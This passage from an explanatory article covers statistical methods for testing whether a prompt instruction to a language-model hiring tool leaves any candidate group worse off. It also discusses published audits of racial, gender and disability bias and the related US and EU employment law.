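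Researchers need to justify the margin they choose. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), says that it is not good practice to pick whatever margin a trial of feasible size can achieve. Researchers who cannot run a large enough trial should acknowledge that they cannot show what they wanted to show. The draft also rejects widening the margin because the drug is assumed to have benefits elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a large expected gain for deaf candidates would not justify a wider margin for candidates with depression.

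A 5-point margin allows a group to receive up to five fewer interview invitations per 100 candidates. A group with a 50% invitation rate could lose up to a tenth of its invitations, while a group with a 10% rate could lose up to half. A tester working with low rates would therefore need a smaller margin.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of language models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, shows how to report such comparisons. It declares its margins beforehand (0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings) and gives the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. It tests for *equivalence*, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin on both sides of zero. The no-group-worse criterion requires only that the interval's lower limit be above the negative margin, because a gain does not count against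 it.

A badly run test can make non-inferiority easier to show. If a model ignores the résumés and answers at random, no group's rate will fall when the tester adds an instruction. Drug regulators use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. A positive control, such as the résumé that won every time after gaining four unthemed honours, gives some assurance that a test has this ability.

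### Why every group must pass its own test

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked out how to combine such tests for a buyer of manufactured goods. Upholstery fabric, for example, has to meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Berger's rule is to test each property separately at the usual level, say 5%, and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*.

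The rule needs no Bonferroni correction. If the added instruction harms candidates with depression by more than the margin, the tester can wrongly clear it only when that group's test gives a false pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other five groups to pass too cannot raise that chance.

The correction was necessary earlier because the tester was looking for a significant gain in any of six results, which gave six chances to be wrong. It is unnecessary when all six groups must pass, because one group's lucky result cannot make up for another's failure.

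Berger also showed that a false pass is most likely when one property only just fails its standard and all the others far exceed theirs. In hiring, this would be an instruction that greatly helps five groups and leaves the sixth worse off by exactly the margin. The chance of a false pass then approaches the full 5%.

The simple rule often fails instructions that deserve to pass. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, constructed tests that pass good products more often with the same limit on false passes. But with two groups and a 5% level, one of their tests passes an instruction with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 and fails one with 0.03 and 0.08, even though the second has stronger evidence for one group and equal evidence for the other. It would even pass an instruction with p-values of 0.46 and 0.48. An employer would struggle to defend such a result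 to the candidates concerned, so the simple rule is the better choice here.

### The number of trials

For a single group whose true rate stays the same, the approximate number of trials needed at baseline, and again with the instruction, is

n = 2p(1 − p) × ((1.645 + z) ÷ Δ)²

where p is the group's selection rate and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false pass at 5%, and z depends on how likely the tester wants a deserved pass to be. For an 80% chance, z is 0.842. With a rate of 50% and a margin of 5 points, n = 0.5 × (2.487 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,240.

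That is not enough for six groups. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that all six pass is only 0.8⁶, or 26%. To raise that to 80%, each group needs a 96.3% chance, because 0.963⁶ is about 0.8. This raises z to 1.793 and requires about 2,360 trials per group in each condition, or roughly 28,400 in total.

| Margin | Trials per condition, one group | Trials per condition for each of six groups |
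|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 310 | 590 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 2,360 |
| 2 points | 7,730 | 14,770 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. Drug regulators normally limit false passes to 2.5% instead of 5%. With that limit, the number of trials needed for a 5-point margin rises to about 1,570 for one group and 2,820 for each of six groups.

The hundreds of trials per condition that Glazko and colleagues recommended would be enough for a margin of about 10 points, but not 5. The ten trials per condition that they ran are enough only for a margin of about 48 points at a baseline rate of 25%. A rate of 25% cannot fall by 48 points, so ten trials could not have tested the criterion properly.

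If the instruction truly raises a group's rate by 5 points, the result lies 10 points above the failure line instead of 5, and about 310 trials are enough for that group. A group like the Depression one may need more trials, because the instruction may not change its rate.

The tester can also evaluate the same candidates with and without the instruction and count only those whose result changes. The formula above assumes that the two sets of answers are unrelated, which at a 50% rate means that half of them would differ. If only 20% differ, equally often in each direction, about 500 candidates are enough for one group, and six groups need about 950 each. Each candidate still needs two evaluations.

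A better analysis cannot remove the problem altogether. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar question in medicine, whether giving a model patients' personal details, such as age and race, improves its results for every group. It measures the gain of the group that benefits least and derives a lower limit on the error rate of any test for that gain. The error rate is the average of the chances of a false pass and a false failure, so guessing has an error rate of 50%. With eight groups and a required gain of 5 points, the formula implies that no test can guarantee an error rate of 25% or less with fewer than about 880 people per group.

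Even a large dataset may be too small if the effect is slight. Cornelis and colleagues used records of 13,337 intensive-care patients to predict who would stay longer than three days. Adding age and race improved overall accuracy by 0.26 percentage points, but accuracy for younger non-White patients fell by 2.16 points. They calculated that any test for a gain of 0.2 points in every group would have an error rate of at least 40%.

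### Testing for gains in some groups and losses in others

A tester may also want to know whether an instruction has opposite effects on different groups. In 1985, Gail and Simon developed a test for whether a treatment helps some patients and harms others. They distinguish this pattern, called a *qualitative* or *crossover interaction*, from effects that differ only in size. An example of the latter is an instruction that raises one group's rate by 8 points and another's by 2.

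The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each group's change by its standard error, which measures how much the change would vary by chance.
2. Square the result.
3. Add up the squares for the groups that gained and, separately, for the groups that lost.
4. Take the smaller of the two sums, Q.

Q is large only when there is strong evidence of both a gain and a loss. With six groups, the result is significant at the 5% level if Q is above 7.48.

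In the earlier example, the rate for deaf candidates rose from 30% to 45% and the rate for candidates with depression fell from 30% to 25%. If four other groups do not change and each group has 400 trials per condition, the sum is 19.7 for gains and 2.5 for losses. Q is the smaller sum, 2.5, which is not significant evidence of opposite effects. The same 5-point fall would become significant at about 1,190 trials per group in each condition.

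In the disability experiment no count fell, so the sum for losses is zero and Q is zero. This does not prove safety, because the test's null hypothesis is that the effects do not go in opposite directions, and ten trials had little chance of rejecting it. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that there is harm. The Depression result is too weak to reject either hypothesis, so we do not yet know whether that group is worse off.

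Q would also be zero if all six groups lost, since there would be no gains to add. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, also describes a test of the assumption that every change is positive. This test uses only the sum for losses, so it is closer to the no-group-worse criterion. With six groups, its threshold is 8.41.

*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) proposed an alternative, the range test, which uses only the largest gain and the largest loss relative to their standard errors. Like the original test, it can detect harm but not rule it out.

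### Ten runs are not ten candidates

All these calculations treat each trial as a separate piece of evidence, but every trial in the disability experiment used versions of the same CV. The p-value of 0.0005 for the Deaf CV is good evidence that the instruction changed how GPT-4 ranked that CV, but not that it would help other deaf candidates.

What matters is how much the instruction's effect differs from one résumé to another. Suppose a tester uses K résumés and runs each one m times in both conditions. Let ρ be the correlation between the changes from two runs of the same résumé. It is 0 if every run is effectively a new candidate, and 1 if repeated runs always give the same change. The approximate number of independent candidates that the data are worth is

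K × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between runs of the same résumé (ρ) is 0.5, running 1,240 different résumés once each gives an effective sample size of 1,240. Running 124 résumés ten times each takes the same number of requests but gives an effective sample size of only about 225. Running one résumé 1,240 times gives about two, and the tester could not estimate ρ from those runs.

Even a small correlation between results for the same test item can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence language models' judgements, combined each set of ten repeats into one value, and values for the same item still had a correlation of 0.066. With 20 such values per item, that correlation would cut the effective sample size by more than half.

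Repeats are still useful because they average out random variation in the model's answers. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, used simulations to estimate the chance of detecting a large effect, 0.8 standard deviations, with different numbers of matched candidate sets and runs. Twelve sets with two runs each gave a 77% chance. Adding a third run raised it to 92%, while using 24 sets with two runs each raised it to 98%. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the chances for the same three designs were 33%, 48% and 66%. But if an instruction helps some candidates and harms others, no number of repeats will show how common each kind of candidate is.

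Testers can use a *mixed model* to separate these sources of variation. A simple version for scores is

score = a + rᵢ + (c + sᵢ) × instruction + noise

As before, "instruction" is 1 with the added instruction and 0 without it. The average score without the instruction is a, and rᵢ is how far résumé i's score without it differs from a. The instruction's average effect is c, and sᵢ is how far its effect on résumé i differs from c. The model estimates how much r and s vary across résumés and uses this to calculate the uncertainty in c. A tester can add similar terms for vacancies and use a related model for yes-or-no decisions.

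The sᵢ term is easy to leave out. Hoffstedde and colleagues let average scores vary by résumé, language model and pair of names, but did not let the instruction's effect vary in the same way. Their confidence interval may therefore be too narrow for résumés and models outside the study.

Sample-size formulas like the one above do not account for this structure. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on repeated tests of which brands language models recommend, favours simulation instead. The tester generates data with a known effect and realistic variation, fits the planned mixed model, and repeats this many times. The share of simulated experiments that detect the effect estimates the chance that the real experiment would detect an effect of that size.

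A study needs to sample vacancies as well as candidates. Gao and colleagues built their 24,024 pairs from 6,006 real job postings, four for each, so their results do not depend on a handful of jobs. By contrast, Yashwant and colleagues ran their test of matching software once, on one fixed set of jobs and candidates, and they warn that some of their borderline findings might change with a different set.

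For a small group, the number of suitable résumés may limit how small a margin a tester can use. If there are 60 résumés from deaf candidates and the instruction changes the decision for a fifth of them, the margin must be at least about 14 percentage points for the instruction to have an 80% chance of passing when it leaves the group no worse off.

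## Who loses when some candidates gain

An employer with ten interview slots will interview ten applicants whichever prompt it uses, so if an added instruction moves one applicant into the top ten, another drops out.

### When the number of places is fixed

Suppose K places are available and the employer fills them all. If the groups have n₁, n₂ and so on candidates, with selection rates r₁, r₂ and so on, then

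n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … = K

An instruction can change groups' selection rates but not K, the number of candidates selected, so a gain for one group means a loss for at least one other. The no-group-worse criterion can hold for every group only if no group's rate changes. A report that shows some groups gaining and none losing must have omitted at least one group that lost.

In an invented example, 10 deaf and 90 hearing candidates compete for 20 places.

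| Group | Baseline | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | +20 points |
| Hearing | 19 of 90 (21.1%) | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | −2.2 points |

Two hearing candidates lose a place, but the hearing group's rate barely changes because the group is large. The drop could pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. A report should therefore give the number of places each group lost as well as the change in its rate.

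In the disability experiment, all 22 extra first places came from the control. That is the right outcome if the marked résumé is stronger.

The person behind the control résumé may also be disabled, since Glazko and colleagues describe it as what a disabled applicant might submit to avoid discrimination. An instruction that rewards people for mentioning a disability can therefore cause someone who hides one to lose a place. Applicants with depression gained nothing by mentioning it in the experiment, and leaving it out would have put them in the control's position, so they would have done badly either way.

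When a model judges each candidate separately, it can approve any number of them. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, approval rates ranged from 13% to 91% across models, so an instruction could in principle raise every group's rate. But an employer with 100 interview slots and 910 approved candidates still has to choose among them. A tester who wants to know who gets an interview has to apply the "all-equal-or-better" criterion to that final choice.

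### Testing a weaker marked résumé

In the pairs Glazko and colleagues tested, the résumé listing disability honours was always at least as strong as the control. A tool would rank that résumé first whether it gave the honours fair credit or favoured anyone who mentioned a disability. To tell these apart, a tester needs pairs in which the résumé that mentions disability is the weaker one.

Castleman and colleagues removed qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. In the disability experiment, a tester could give both résumés the same four honours, name a disability in only one, and then delete the research experience from that résumé, which the vacancy listed as a preference. The other résumé, the control, should then rank first every time.

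A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a tool compares two candidates' merit with a random error (a standard deviation of 5 points), and also adds or subtracts points for the disability signal. The marked résumé comes first with probability

Φ((merit difference + adjustment) ÷ 5)

where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a value. The table shows how often the marked résumé comes first under three adjustments.

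| Marked résumé | Right answer | 6 points off | No adjustment | 6 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger by 5 points | 100% | 42% | 84% | 99% |
| Equal | 50% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Weaker by 5 points | 0% | 1% | 16% | 58% |

If the baseline tool takes 6 points off marked résumés, an instruction that removes the penalty raises the rate at which a stronger marked candidate ranks first from 42% to 84%. An instruction that replaces the penalty with a 6-point bonus raises that rate to 99%, but it also ranks a weaker marked candidate first more than half the time. A tester who used only stronger marked résumés would choose the second instruction, because a larger bonus always looks better in that test.

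Weaker résumés alone would mislead in the opposite direction, since the biased baseline makes almost no mistakes on them. A tester therefore needs both kinds of pair, with the same difference in merit. A tool that treats the groups alike makes mistakes equally often in each, here 16% of the time. (This amounts to comparing the over-assessment rates of the two groups.)

The results for the customised GPT give mixed evidence on whether it favours any mention of disability. Such a preference should have helped the Depression and Autism résumés, but they usually lost. The Disability and Deaf résumés, however, came first in 19 of 20 trials, well above the rate for athletics and Seattle honours under ordinary GPT-4. That could be fair credit or a bonus for those two groups.

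Castleman and colleagues tested weaker candidates from each group, though not to evaluate an added instruction. When one candidate was better, the models overrated the weaker one at similar rates for each race and sex. When the candidates were equal and the models had to choose, they picked White men least often. The size of this preference varied by model and job. It was negligible in GPT-5, and it shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job.

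Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may be causing group signals to override qualifications. But their own results fit a milder explanation, in which the preference matters mostly between similarly qualified candidates. It could still decide who gets an interview for a competitive job with many similar applicants.

### Which groups the models favour

The risk of overcorrection depends partly on which groups a model already favours. The table gives results for seven of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, with gaps in percentage points.

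| Model | Release | Candidates approved | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | not clear | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | not clear | 0.53 for women |
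| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | not clear | not clear |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias, ten favoured women. The researchers think newer training methods reversed the bias, but they did not test any training method. They also included only one model from 2023, which may not be typical of that year.

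Names can affect individual decisions even when the gap between groups is small. GPT-oss-120b approved only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 1,421, so the two almost cancelled out. Its overall approval rate of 13% implies that, among pairs with at least one approval, about 60% had only one. Random variation may explain some of these differences. Whatever the cause, one of two people with the same qualifications lost an interview in each of these pairs, and a comparison of group rates would not reveal it.

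The rest of the prompt can also create a preference. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of job adverts, each pair with the same job title but different wording. The inclusive version used phrases about equal opportunity and welcomed under-represented candidates, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which the researchers call coded exclusion. Six small models then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate.

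| Candidate | Coded exclusion | Inclusive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.16 | 7.16 | +1.00 |
| Asian American | 6.69 | 8.26 | +1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 6.41 | 8.38 | +1.97 |
| Black or African American | 6.25 | 8.45 | +2.20 |

Moving from the exclusionary adverts to the inclusive ones raises every group's average score, so it passes the no-group-worse criterion. But White candidates go from 0.09 points behind the next-lowest group to 1.10 points behind. If an employer used such scores to fill a fixed number of places, White candidates would probably get fewer of them, even though their average score had risen.

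Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this "prosocial overcorrection", but the experiment is weak evidence of unfair assessment. The models were recommending jobs to people, so it may have been reasonable to recommend to a Black job seeker an employer that welcomed under-represented candidates. The profiles also stated the candidate's race and gave no qualifications. A real résumé would give a model much more information, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect their design exaggerated the effects.

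The table also lacks a neutral reference point, so readers can't separate a bonus under one advert from a penalty under the other. A second experiment comes closer to providing one. The models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job, and one version of the prompt did not specify a race. Compared with that version, Black job seekers' interest was 0.30 points higher for inclusive adverts and 0.57 lower for exclusionary ones. For Hispanic job seekers, it was 0.34 higher and 0.18 lower. Kitahara and Yamaguchi treat the whole difference as a penalty linked to race, but for Hispanic job seekers most of it was a bonus.

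The averages also hide opposite patterns. With inclusive adverts, Gemma 3 scored non-White candidates up to 2.03 points above White ones. With exclusionary adverts, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones. An instruction that corrected Mistral's bias could make Gemma's worse.

### Bias or remedy?

Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair, because a screening tool should treat candidates equally whatever their race or sex. On this view, someone who loses an interview because of their name has the same complaint whether the name suggests a Black or a White person.

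Others see such a preference as a possible remedy. Two candidates with equal résumés may not be equally able if one had to overcome more to get there. Human employers have also tended to favour White names, so a model that favours other names at the first stage might make the final result more equal. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the question contested and say they use "overcorrection" only descriptively.

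These arguments could justify a preference that someone designed for a purpose, but they are much less convincing for one that a model happens to have. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear gap. Neither result reflects an employer's judgement about how much help Black applicants need. The preference also depends on a name, so it benefits applicants with favoured names even if they faced few obstacles, and misses applicants who faced many but have other names.

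An employer that wants to make allowances can write a narrower rule, such as not counting a career gap due to illness against a candidate. It can then test whether the model follows that rule, and explain the rule to an applicant who loses out.

### What American law compares

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It allows claims of *disparate treatment*, where someone is treated worse because of their group, and of *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice excludes more of one group. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power, a case about an employer that required a high-school education or a test score.

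Neither kind of legal claim depends on how a group did under an earlier prompt, so an employer could meet the no-group-worse criterion and still break the law.

The best-known measure of disparate impact is the *four-fifths rule*, from the Uniform Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Such a gap is a warning sign rather than proof, and smaller gaps can also count as adverse impact. The reference group is whichever has the highest rate, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as the majority group. In Anzenberg and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o selected Asian candidates most often (76.6%), so White candidates, at 68.5%, had an impact ratio of about 0.89.

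The rule can therefore also flag a disadvantage for men or White candidates. Claude 3 Haiku's 25% approval rate and 5.80-point gap imply rates of about 27.9% for women and 22.1% for men, a ratio of 0.79, which would raise a warning. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names gives a ratio of 0.98, which would not.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios from an independent audit. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not disability. The law sets no minimum ratio.

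For tools that produce scores, the city's rules use the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. At most half of the candidates can score above the median, so the number of places is limited. If an added instruction raises everyone's score by 10 points, the median also rises by 10 and the ratios between the groups' shares stay the same.

In a disparate-impact case, an employer with a low ratio can still defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can then win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Adding an instruction to the prompt might be such an alternative, but only if the tool still chose suitable candidates.

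### Changes in federal policy

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give them lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also said that courts should presume selection procedures to be job-related.

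The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, and did not change the law. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, and state laws still apply, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Gao and colleagues report that in the same month a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large companies. The applicants allege that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age.

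The Guidelines were still in force when the Justice Department issued its opinion, but they may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the Uniform Guidelines, has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC withdrew two other documents, both nearly 40 years old, on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

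Supporters of disparate-impact law say it protects everyone. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the main question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires, and that the law protects qualified workers of all backgrounds from tools that don't.

### Instructions that favour a group

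The law on disparate treatment also protects majority groups. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), a heterosexual woman said she had lost a promotion and then her position to gay colleagues. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lower court's requirement that she meet an extra condition because she belonged to a majority group. It did not decide whether her employer had discriminated, but the ruling means that a White or male applicant who loses out because of a model's bias faces the same standard of proof as anyone else.

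Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding 5 points to every woman's test score would plainly break this rule. It is less clear whether a language model's résumé score counts as a score on such a test. Telling the model to favour women would be legally risky either way, because that is an instruction to treat applicants differently by sex.

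An instruction to judge everyone by the same criteria is much safer, but an employer's reason for choosing it could still matter. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

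That leaves room to compare prompts before using one on real applicants. But the Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that a neutral step meant to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that is "balanced down". An employer that chose a prompt because it was more accurate would be in a stronger position than one that chose it to reach a particular racial balance.

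### Why disability is different

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled people but expressly bars claims that an employer discriminated against someone for not having a disability. If an added instruction favoured disabled candidates, a non-disabled applicant who lost a place could not sue under the ADA for that reason. The bar would not stop a candidate with depression from suing if the tool ranked them lower because of it, even if the tool treated deaf candidates well.

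The ADA also requires employers to make *reasonable accommodations*, changes that let a disabled person apply for or do a job, unless these would cause undue hardship. For example, an applicant might need a different form of assessment. An instruction added to the prompt is not a substitute for an accommodation, because it applies to everyone and isn't tailored to one applicant's needs.

Neither the four-fifths rule nor New York City's audit covers disability. The ADA prohibits selection criteria that screen out a disabled person, or a group of disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can therefore violate the ADA if its tool wrongly screens out one disabled candidate, even if disabled candidates do well on average.

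### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk and imposes duties on documentation, risk management and human oversight, but it does not set a required impact ratio. Separate equality laws prohibit unequal treatment, as well as neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. They also require reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

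In Marschall (1997), the EU's highest court allowed a German state to prefer women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented, as long as each man's individual circumstances could change the decision. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put adequately qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified candidates of the other sex. An employer that tested an instruction only on stronger marked résumés would not know whether its tool also put weaker marked candidates ahead of better-qualified ones.
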